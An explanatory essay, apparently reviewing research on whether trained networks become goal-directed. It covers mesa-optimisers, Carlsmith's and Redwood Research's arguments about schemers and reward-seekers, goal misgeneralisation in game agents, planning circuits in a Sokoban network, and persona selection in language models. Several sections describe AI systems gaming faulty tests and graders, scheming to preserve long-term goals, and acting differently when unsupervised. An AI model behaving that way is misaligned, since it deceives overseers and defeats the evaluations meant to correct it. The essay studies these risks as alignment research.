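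Another of their arguments is about compression. A list of directions through a long maze needs an entry for every turn, whereas a general method for finding a path is fairly short. If training strongly favoured short programs, it might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it had seen only one. Similarly, searching ahead with good judgement works well in all of the enormous number of chess positions, but search would not help a network learn random labels.

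However, a short program can require a lot of computation, because it can run the same few instructions repeatedly. An ordinary network can't do this in a single pass, since each layer has its own weights and runs once. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple components without loops, and Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimiser. If they are right, compression may favour search much less in a network that answers in one pass than in a language model that reasons in writing. Penalties on large weights could also favour a compact rule over a goal.

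Hubinger and colleagues expect several other conditions to make mesa-optimisers more likely. A larger network can represent more algorithms, and a network with memory can store the intermediate results of a search. Having people in the data may also matter, because predicting what people will do often involves working out how they will pursue their goals. A network that can do this might use the same method to choose its own actions. This applies especially to language models, because people wrote most of the text they learn from.

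Other conditions make mesa-optimisers less likely. A few rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so a network trained only on that game doesn't need search. A penalty on computing time favours good responses worked out in advance over search. If engineers build a search procedure into the system, the network has less need to learn one. Gradient descent also has to reach the mesa-optimiser through small changes that mostly improve performance, and a partly formed search procedure may be useless. In 2019, developers used far more computation to train most networks than to run them, so Hubinger and colleagues thought those networks would mainly consist of finely tuned heuristics. This argument is weaker for models that reason at length before they answer.

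### What a general agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good at enough multi-step tasks must contain a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed that an intelligent machine doesn't need an internal model because it can use the world as its own model, but the proof rules this out for such agents. The result bears on whether simple dispositions can cover varied tasks.

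Their theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities P that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. Every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. It receives a goal as an input, such as "reach state A and then state B". Goals can have up to n steps and can include alternatives. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe which actions the agent takes for different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

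|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose that a door handle works 90% of the time and that the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. The estimate is within 4.5 percentage points of the truth if the agent does this for goals of up to 101 steps, and within 1.4 points if it does so for goals of up to 1,001 steps.

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose. For example, the agent might succeed if it first turns left and the handle then works on at most k of the next 100 tries, or if it first turns right and the handle then works on more than k. A competent agent turns right when k is 80 and left when k is 98. The k at which it switches shows roughly how often the handle works. The proof needs only about n goals of this kind, so the agent doesn't have to be good at everything.

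Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment and to agents that choose partly at random, as most trained policies do. The result for partly random agents requires δ to be below one-half. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller range of goals is enough.

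The theorem has an exception for short-sighted agents, which have to reach each goal with their next action. Even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, we may learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices, because it can pick the best action without knowing how often that action works. A robot that only has to grab the litter in front of it could therefore do its job perfectly without a model of the world.

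An agent can have a model of the world without having a goal. A rule-based robot, for example, can keep track of the bin and still choose its actions by rule. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. The theorem even applies to a complete lookup table. An observer could calculate the probabilities from the table, although no part of it makes predictions.

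The theorem therefore weakens one reason for doubting that goals are more compact than dispositions, though it doesn't prove that they are. A goal seemed to need many weights, partly because some of them have to predict where actions lead. If any agent that is good at long and varied tasks must already contain information about where actions lead, adding a goal might take few extra weights. That depends on whether the information is in a form the network can use to make predictions or is scattered among thousands of responses.

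The agents in the theorem also receive their goals from outside, much as a language model receives instructions. Varied tasks might therefore teach a network to pursue whatever outcome its instructions specify, without giving it a lasting goal of its own. But following instructions doesn't always earn the most reward, and when it doesn't, training may favour some other motive.

### Three kinds of motive that earn the same reward

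The behavioural selection model predicts which motives training will favour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by an AI safety organisation, summarises the model and develops it further. The model treats an AI as a collection of computations that influence its actions. A computation gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. For an AI that writes programs, a simple version of the chain of causes is:

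actions → tests passed and grader's score → reward → influence in deployment → later consequences

Deployment is the period when people use the finished system. To apply the model, we choose a motive, place its object on the chain, and ask whether an AI that competently pursued that object would also earn high reward.

Suppose that each program earns one point for every test it passes, out of ten, and up to five points from a second AI that grades its quality. Two of the tests are faulty, so a correct program fails them. An AI that simply wants to write correct programs might pass eight tests and get four points from the grader, which makes 12. Three other kinds of AI could get all 15:

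- A reward-seeker represents reward as an outcome and chooses actions in order to get it. It writes special code to pass the faulty tests and adds whatever impresses the grader.
- A schemer wants something that comes after deployment, such as long-term power. It does the same things as the reward-seeker, because training will change or replace it if it scores badly.
- A kludge has one motive for making tests pass and another for impressing the grader. Neither motive is for reward, but together they earn all of it.

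In this simple version, the developers choose which AI to deploy by reward alone, so selection can't favour any of the three over the others. Selection does disfavour the AI that wants to write correct programs, but only because the reward is flawed. If the developers fixed the tests and the grader, that AI could get full marks too.

The model defines motives by behaviour, so a system counts as wanting the tests to pass if it acts as if it were choosing actions for their effect on test results. A kludge may therefore contain action dispositions, narrow goals or both, and we can predict that training will produce a kludge without knowing which of these it will contain.

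Adding more kinds of task tends to favour a general motive over a kludge of narrow ones. Suppose the developers add a new task, such as writing reports for people to mark. None of the kludge's motives fits this task, but the AI may already know what sort of report would get a high mark. When a more general motive, such as wanting reward, leads the AI to use that knowledge, the update strengthens the general motive. With 100 kinds of task, training can strengthen a general motive in all of them, but it can strengthen a motive for passing tests only in tasks that have tests.

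However, developers may use only a few kinds of reward. If test results always determine the reward for programming problems, a single motive for passing tests is enough for a million problems, even though each needs a different program. A kludge with one motive for each kind of reward could then earn nearly all the available reward.

This makes the first premise of the argument ambiguous. In the formula by Hubinger and colleagues, N might be a million if we count the programs an AI has to write, but three if we count the kinds of reward it has to earn. Training could therefore make a network goal-directed within each task, searching for a program that passes the tests, while leaving it with a few unconnected motives. So varied tasks are a reason to expect planning, but not a single overall goal unless what earns reward also varies.

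### Counting the possible goals

If several motives earn the same reward, something other than reward must determine which one training produces. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the main candidates, one of which is the number of possible models with each kind of motive. A reward-seeker has to want reward, but a schemer could want paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else, provided its goal covers a long enough period. There are therefore many more possible schemers than possible reward-seekers. According to what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, this alone is reason to expect training to produce a schemer.

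Carlsmith doesn't accept the strict version. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that tells us little about where he will eat unless we know which food he prefers. Training might likewise favour one whole class of motives over another. It can also overcome a very large difference in numbers. Suppose there are 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the range of possibilities. A hundred steps would then be enough to cancel the difference, and large training runs have far more steps than that. Carlsmith instead relies on a "hazy" version, which treats the many routes to scheming as a reason to take it seriously but doesn't calculate a probability from their number.

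Another objection is that the result depends on how we count. *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then a random line between two points on the edge. The chance that this line is longer than a side of the triangle is one-third if we choose its two ends at random, one-half if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through that point at right angles to the radius, and one-quarter if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Counting goals raises the same problem, because we could count either descriptions of goals or the weight settings that produce them, and get different proportions.

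A commenter replied that human-friendly goals would be rare on almost any way of counting. The author answered that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for animals at least as clever as a mouse would presumably produce legs, yet natural selection has produced legs many times. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it deserves less weight the further the method of counting is from how training works.

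Critics also point out that the same reasoning would imply that networks never generalise. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 sums. If training covers 5,000 of them, 113<sup>7,769</sup> functions fit the training data perfectly, and only one of these gets all the other sums right, yet networks often learn that one. This objection is strong against the strict argument but weaker against the hazy one, because before anyone had tried the experiment, it would have been reasonable to think that networks might memorise the training data, as they do when they have too little of it.

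### Simplicity and speed

A schemer may also have a simpler goal, since almost any long-term goal, including the simplest, would lead it to earn reward. Carlsmith tries to estimate how many parameters this would save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up to about a million parameters, or a millionth of the total. But a schemer has to understand honesty anyway to appear honest, so it saves only the parameters needed to connect the concept to its motives. If the model had 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, a 50-bit label could pick one out, so the saving might be about 50 parameters.

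If simplicity alone determined an AI's goals, we should also expect very strange ones. An AI trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting as much hydrogen as possible, if that were the simplest goal. Carlsmith doubts this and finds it more plausible that a schemer's goal would have some connection to its training, such as getting gold over all time.

Pressure for speed probably works against schemers. A schemer has to work out that earning reward will help it achieve its goals, and it has to keep checking whether it could now do better by other means. Carlsmith supposes that working out the value of reward takes 10 of the 10,000 steps that a large network can perform in sequence. That is 0.1% of its computation, a much larger share than the millionth of its parameters that scheming might save. But the two shares aren't directly comparable, and a model with memory could store the conclusion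 instead of working it out each time. The extra steps also matter only if the network could have used them for the task, or if the developers penalise long reasoning.

Redwood Research gives a related reason to expect reward-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer pursues reward as a means to a long-term goal, so it needs some mechanism for stopping if reward no longer serves that goal. If that situation never arises in training, nothing maintains the mechanism, and it may decay. The AI would then pursue reward for its own sake.

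The same considerations might favour a kludge over both. Carlsmith imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years, one out of love for it and the other for a payment at the end. The one who loves it will probably stack them better, having developed many small brick-related preferences and habits. The comparison with AI is loose, because people also get bored and tired, but a network with limited capacity could likewise do better by using that capacity directly on the task.

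Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about mesa-optimisers. Just as people dislike pain without working out how an injury affects their chances of having descendants, a network can save computation by having a goal that is close to its actions and usually leads to reward. The risk is that pursuing this goal may later stop leading to reward. One of the paper's examples is a cleaning robot whose goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well in training, but if it comes across a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil.

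A penalty on computing time could therefore make a mesa-optimiser less likely to develop, but if one does develop, the penalty could make it more likely to have a shortcut goal of this kind.

### Where training starts

These comparisons are between finished networks, but gradient descent also has to reach such a network. Carlsmith considers how an AI might acquire a goal that extends beyond the period its training rewards. Goals may have no time limit by default. An AI that gets five minutes for each mathematics problem might learn the goal "solve this problem", which doesn't expire when the five minutes are up. But if it spent the time writing a letter urging future mathematicians to solve the problem, it would get no reward, and training would weaken the goal. Developers can also set up such choices deliberately, although an AI that understands its training might recognise them as tests.

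Even if schemers earn more reward, it is less clear that gradient descent could turn an AI with short-term goals into one, because every small step along the way would also have to earn more reward. Carlsmith compares this to adjusting the brain of someone who mainly wants to spend time with family. No tiny change to the connections would make that person devote their life to the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule out that gradient descent could create a schemer this way, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable. For example, many people have found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve.

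Pretraining may matter more than any of these factors in current language models. Many of them probably finish reinforcement learning without discovering tricks that would have earned more reward, so their behaviour remains close to what they learned from text. This could favour the motives that developers intend, because human writing contains many examples of people who try to be helpful, and developers can describe the character they want in the model's instructions. But it could also preserve bad motives. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) experimented with a model that researchers had prepared to behave differently when unsupervised, and found that reinforcement learning tended to amplify whichever motive was dominant at the start.

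### Other motives close to reward

Redwood Research later widened the category of reward-seekers to "fitness-seekers", meaning any AI that wants to be selected or wants something that leads closely to selection. One kind wants reward for the whole task. Another wants a high return on its current action, meaning the total reward that follows it, usually with later rewards counting for less. Most reinforcement learning on language models gives a single reward at the end of the task, so these two kinds behave the same way. They would behave differently if training rewarded separate actions in the same task by conflicting standards.

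An influence-seeker wants to be the AI that people end up using, even if it has to give up reward. Developers might be able to tell it from a reward-seeker with what Redwood Research calls an honest test, in which they truthfully offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless in a contained setting. A reward-seeker should accept even if it knows that the developers won't deploy it afterwards, while an influence-seeker should refuse because it wants to be deployed. This is like a devaluation test in reverse, since it keeps the reward and removes the deployment that usually follows.

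However, a refusal is hard to interpret. A schemer would refuse for much the same reason as an influence-seeker, and an AI with the intended motives would refuse because the action is harmful. A reward-seeker might also refuse if it didn't believe the offer.

Once developers reject models that fail honest tests, deployment no longer depends on reward alone, which puts reward-seekers at a disadvantage. Redwood Research warns that developers who keep retraining until they see no misbehaviour may end up with influence-seekers or schemers instead of an AI with the intended motives.

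Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misaligned motives of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. We would expect this incoherence from a kludge. The trend towards fitness-seeking could mean that more varied rewards are favouring a general motive, but a kludge that had acquired a motive for each common kind of test would behave in much the same way.

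## What has been found inside game-playing networks

Different motives can produce the same behaviour, so researchers have tried to find out what trained networks represent. Much of this work uses games, because an experimenter can easily redraw a level and watch what changes. Most of the networks below learned from reward alone. They are model-free, meaning that nobody gave them a model of the game or a search procedure, so any planning they do must have developed in training.

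### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. They still got past the obstacles, so they had kept their skills.

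An agent can also touch the coin by accident on its way through a level. *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent might have the wrong goal, such as being as far right as possible, or it might have no goal, only a disposition to move right and to jump when something is in the way. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was aiming for the wall at the end of the level by making that wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times, so it was not aiming for the wall. But a goal of being far to the right and a disposition to move right would both produce this result. A better test would be a level where the only way to the right begins with a long detour to the left,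 provided that training had contained no such detours.

The training algorithm also used a critic, which learns to estimate future reward. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. So we couldn't have predicted from these estimates what the agent would do at the permeable wall.

Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness purely by behaviour. They call an agent goal-directed if assuming that it pursues some reward helps us predict what it does. They note that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

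In the same paper, one result of the experiment with keys and chests favours a disposition. The game displays the keys an agent has collected in a corner of the screen. Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach them and left the remaining chests unopened. A disposition to approach anything that looks like a key would explain this better than a goal of having keys, since the agent already had the keys it was trying to reach.

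Later work has made such behaviour more predictable but has not established the mechanism behind it. Brown and Young modelled each of their maze agents with a few numbers for how strongly it was drawn to particular colours and shapes, and simulated how reward would change these numbers. The model predicted the agents' choices well from their training history alone. The details of training seem to matter a lot. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than colour, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

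### A maze network with a movable target

Langosco and colleagues had also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these networks, which had 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese had always been within the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others.

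Three distances predicted which of the two the network would choose in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even when the researchers controlled for the number of steps to reach it. An agent that planned its route should choose based on the number of steps, because it can't walk through walls. This result looks more like a response to how close the cheese appears.

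About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high numbers followed the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the numbers in these channels with ones recorded in another maze. When the other maze had cheese in a different place, the network's preferred move at a fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the preferred move changed in only 11%.

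Mini and colleagues could also redirect the network by changing one of 32,768 activations. When they set this activation, in a single channel, to a high value, the network often moved to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network probably had other ways of tracking the cheese. It was harder to steer the network to places far from the route to the top-right corner.

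This is evidence that the network has a target that an experimenter can partly replace without changing how the network reaches it, but it isn't yet evidence of planning. The edited channels seem to record where the cheese is, so the edit may work like showing the network cheese in a different place. The disposition robot would also drive to the window if we could make it see a bin there. The network may work out a route to the cheese, or it may have learned which turn to take when cheese lies in a certain direction. The network was also still drawn to the corner after the edits, so they replaced only one of at least two things that guided it.

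### Reading plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a better game for detecting planning. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets on a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single bad push can make a level impossible to finish.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that plays Sokoban very well. The version in the studies below has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. It runs through all three layers three times before each move and carries information to the next move. DRC agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first. This suggested that they use the time to plan, but there could have been another explanation.

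In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

They first trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict "never". Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer had for that square. These probes were far more accurate than probes given the board itself, so their accuracy didn't simply come from the positions of the boxes and walls.

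When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the researchers could watch these routes develop. In one level, the first route went through a corridor that the box would have blocked, leaving another box out of reach. The network soon replaced it with a longer route that avoided the problem. In other levels, two routes led to the same target at first, and the network redirected one of them.

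The network also formed plans in situations that had never occurred in training. It connected boxes to targets when there were five or six of each, and even when the agent was missing from the board. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes changed its plan and sometimes kept the old one. Bush and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate particular behaviours, so they don't show how often each occurs.

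Extra time improved the network's plans. When the agent stood still for five steps, the network ran through its layers 15 more times, and the probes' predictions of what the agent would eventually do became steadily more accurate. The researchers also built levels in which the obvious first push would block the entrance to a corridor with another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed two extra steps to do so when it was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. We would expect this if a search has to work back from the end of the corridor before it can affect the first move.

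### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues then edited the plans, because a probe can find information that a network doesn't use. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without the edit, the agent chose the short route. The edit added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

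| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe's patterns | Agent's path, random patterns | Box's route, probe's patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates varied widely among the random patterns, so some disturbances were enough to divert the agent. The probe's patterns still worked much better, especially in the third layer. The researchers edited only the start of the long route, so the network had to complete the rest itself.

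Another experiment is stronger evidence against a simple trigger. In a new set of 200 levels, the agent had to avoid blocking a corridor, and it failed every level unless it had extra time. The researchers added the pattern for "the agent will step into the corridor here" to the corridor's entrance square. When they made this edit in the second layer, the agent often pushed the box out of the way first and solved the level. The edit specified a later step, and the network changed its immediate action to make that step possible.

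The plans also appeared at about the point in training when the network began to benefit from extra time. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. The copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately tended to gain more from extra time, measured by how many more of 1,000 levels they solved. This correlation is weaker evidence than the edits, because many abilities improve together early in training.

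*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) offers some further support. A team of AI research agents investigated whether a trained Sokoban network formed internal plans, without web access or Bush and colleagues' findings. On average, the agents recovered 75.8% of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues' 2025 paper. They did better at decoding plans than at changing behaviour by editing them, and they missed the finding that the network searches from both ends. The replication is not fully independent, because the 2025 paper may have been in the AI models' training data.

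### The algorithm step by step

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network builds its plans. They studied another DRC with the same layout, trained for 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels. They found that 59 of its 96 channels (32 per layer) store parts of the plan, and called these path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box to the right from there.

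The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. **Start.** Filters that detect boxes and targets switch on path channels in the squares next to them.
2. **Extend.** Other weights copy a high number to the next square in the same direction. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker connections let a path turn, so it usually continues straight until something stops it.
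3. **Stop.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which cancel the extension.
4. **Backtrack.** If a path reaches a dead end, the negative numbers spread back along it and erase it. An alternative that branched off earlier can then grow.
5. **Choose.** Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one remains.
6. **Act.** The network copies the box's route into channels for the agent's own movements, adds a path from the agent to the box, and picks out the next move.

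Some path channels hold moves for the next 10 or so steps, and others hold later ones. This lets the network plan to push one box to the right through a square and later push a different box down through the same square.

To test whether the path channels matter, the researchers erased what those channels had stored from the previous step. This reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The difference wasn't only due to the number of channels, because erasing the stored contents of 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 41.3%.

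They also edited channels to make the agent take a different next move, and tested this on 10,000 moves. Editing the channels for box movements worked 86.3% of the time, slightly more than the 82.5% for an earlier method based on probes. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier method. The channels for the agent's own movements affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test didn't account for this.

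The researchers also tested individual steps. To check backtracking, they made the negative numbers at dead ends positive. This preserved the neighbouring part of the path in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses. When they cut the connections through which two directions compete, two equally good routes both stayed active. Four more networks trained from different random starting weights developed similar path channels and ways of extending paths, and most showed the same competition between directions.

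### A planner for one kind of goal

Each step of this algorithm is a local rule, typically something like "if the square behind this one is marked right, mark this one right too". On its own, such a rule would be a trigger, and it represents nothing about where the box should end up. But the network finds a route by applying these rules repeatedly to a representation of future moves before it acts, so a network built from simple responses can still plan.

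It is less clear whether the network has a goal that someone could replace. The location of the goal is easy to replace, because the same weights work wherever the targets are. They also work on boards much larger than the 10 × 10 ones used in training. The original network could solve a winding type of level only up to 15 × 15, because the paths faded as they grew longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied two groups of weights by 1.2, it solved these levels up to 25 × 25.

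The kind of goal seems to be built into the planner. The network has filters that detect boxes and targets, so its paths start there, and the paths stop where a box can't go. The edits in both studies changed routes or single moves, and none made the network use its search for a different purpose, such as keeping boxes off the targets. No known part of the Sokoban network works like the scoring function of a traditional chess program, so the evidence fits a planner specialized for one kind of goal better than a general planner with a separate goal that can be changed.

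The network's preference for short routes shows how a goal can be part of the search process. Training encouraged short routes by subtracting 0.1 from the reward for every step. The network seems to choose whichever route connects first, rather than representing the length of each route and comparing them. The first to connect is normally the shortest because paths grow one square at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly completed routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares left to fill in, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one.

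Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser and that its path channels work somewhat like a learned value function. The evidence for search is very good, but Hubinger's definition also requires an internally represented objective. In this network, the objective is harder to separate from the rules for starting, stopping and choosing paths. We could reasonably call the network a mesa-optimiser if we allow its objective to be spread across those rules.

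Parts of the algorithm also remain unexplained. The network sometimes moves one box part of the way, switches to a second and then returns to the first, and the researchers don't know what determines when it switches. Slightly moving an obstacle or the agent can also change which plan the network selects, for no obvious reason. The network may have further heuristics alongside the search.

### Subgoals in networks that predict actions

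Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) found goals that are easier to exchange, but in networks that had learned by prediction instead of reward. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, they recorded expert agents visiting coloured locations in a set order while avoiding walls. Some agents moved around a grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. They then trained networks to predict each agent's next action and, to some extent, what it would observe next. The recordings had no labels showing which location an agent was heading for, or that it was heading for one at all.

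Probes could nevertheless decode the current subgoal from the grid network's activations. The probes' confidence rose as the agent moved and its destination became clearer. At this stage, the subgoal belonged to the agent whose behaviour the network was predicting.

The researchers then turned the predictor into an agent. For each subgoal, they trained a small controller that changed the activations in one layer, and they left the original network's weights alone. With e for the activations and U for the controller's matrix of weights, the change was:

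e ← e + Ue

With the right controller switched on, the network's predicted actions took it to the chosen location. By switching controllers in sequence, the researchers got it to complete tasks longer than those in training, with subgoals combined in new orders. The success rate was high, and highest when the controller was near the middle of the network. The later layers presumably turn a subgoal into particular movements.

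Here an experimenter can replace the subgoal without changing the rest of the network, which is much closer to a goal slot than anything found in the Sokoban network. But the researchers trained the controllers on examples of each subgoal, so some of the skill may be in the controllers. They also chose the order of the subgoals, so this experiment doesn't show that the network can plan a whole task. A controller might simply switch on a set of dispositions for approaching one colour.

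Kobayashi and colleagues next trained a second network to discover the controllers and when to switch between them, without subgoal labels. Reinforcement learning could then choose among these controllers instead of individual actions, and this succeeded on tasks with rare rewards where ordinary reinforcement learning on the original network failed. If a network already has useful subgoals, reward can apparently strengthen the choice of a subgoal without having to build up each movement separately.

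### Which training conditions went with planning

Planning developed in Sokoban but apparently not in CoinRun, and the number of levels doesn't explain the difference. The standard CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was at the right-hand end of all of them, so moving right always worked. In Sokoban, the boxes and targets are in new places each time, and no fixed direction or landmark leads to a solution.

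Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to seek coins anywhere. In the maze game, however, agents kept heading for the top-right corner until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large.

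Variety of this kind removes a misleading cue, but it doesn't necessarily produce planning. An agent that gets the coin wherever it is may only have replaced a disposition to move right with one to approach coins. Approaching coins works well if the coin is usually in view and a wrong turn does little harm. In Sokoban, however, pushing each box towards the nearest target often makes the level unsolvable, so training rewards a network for taking later moves into account.

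The design of the network may also matter. A DRC has a grid of activations that matches the board, and it can refine a plan over several runs through its layers. But Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a more ordinary design, and in DRC agents that run through their layers only once per move. This suggests the game matters more than the repeated runs, though both designs process images in a way that suits a grid. Taufeeque and colleagues note that a transformer might learn a different algorithm.

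The sequence models probably learned to represent destinations because they were trained to predict the behaviour of agents with many different destinations, and keeping track of the destination could improve their predictions. Training on purposeful behaviour therefore seems to be another way for a network to acquire goal representations, even if no reward ever depends on its own actions.

These comparisons are only suggestive, because the games, networks and training methods all differed. A more direct test would be to train the same DRC on Sokoban levels whose targets are always in one corner, and then look for path channels. If the network still searched backwards from the targets, the risk of irreversible mistakes might be enough to produce planning. If it had only learned to push boxes towards that corner, varied target positions would seem necessary too.

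## What has been found in language models

Language models, like the networks that Kobayashi and colleagues trained, learn by predicting purposeful behaviour, but they learn from much more data. Pretraining text describes many people who want things, say why, and try to get them. A language model therefore represents goals and characters before developers train it with any reward.

A strong existing route receives most of the credit for a reward, so the routes a model has before further training affect the competition between goals and dispositions. Pretraining may establish routes for "what a helpful person would want here" or "what would get a high mark". The remaining questions are which of these further training strengthens, and whether the model uses them to choose its actions or only to write convincingly about people who choose theirs that way.

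### Characters before rewards

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, propose an answer to the first of these questions. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they argue that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas. In one of their examples, Linda asks David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Developers then train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". On this account, this training mostly refines the model's picture of the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

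To predict the effect of a training example, we ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, the idea treats training as Bayesian updating:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | character)

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a model starts out 90% confident that the Assistant is honest and competent, 9% that it is careless and 1% that it is malicious. An honest, competent programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of programs, a careless one in 20% and a malicious one in 50%. Training on insecure programs then shifts the probabilities like this:

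| Insecure programs seen | Honest and competent | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 28% | 56% | 16% |
| 2 | 1% | 58% | 40% |
| 5 | 0% | 8% | 92% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters might have supplied it equally often, and the probabilities wouldn't have changed. Marks and colleagues think this strict version is probably too strong, but the looser idea explains some odd results. A model trained to use archaic bird names also began to give the number of US states as 38, as it was in the nineteenth century. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

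Some behaviour seems to come directly from pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human taste for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning with a remark about hiding a secret goal, it went on to say that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories about dangerous AI. Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have rewarded either response.

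Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. Pushing activations away from the Assistant made models respond as if they were not AI assistants. The direction already exists before models are trained as assistants, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find representations from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse of pretrained representations look more common than it is.

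They expect training to reuse characters because adapting an existing structure is easier than building another one beside it, which is also why evolution turned one set of forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But reuse isn't inevitable. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human characters to draw on, and Donoway and colleagues found that small pretrained language models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. As developers do more reinforcement learning, the characters from pretraining could matter less.

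### What a persona leaves open

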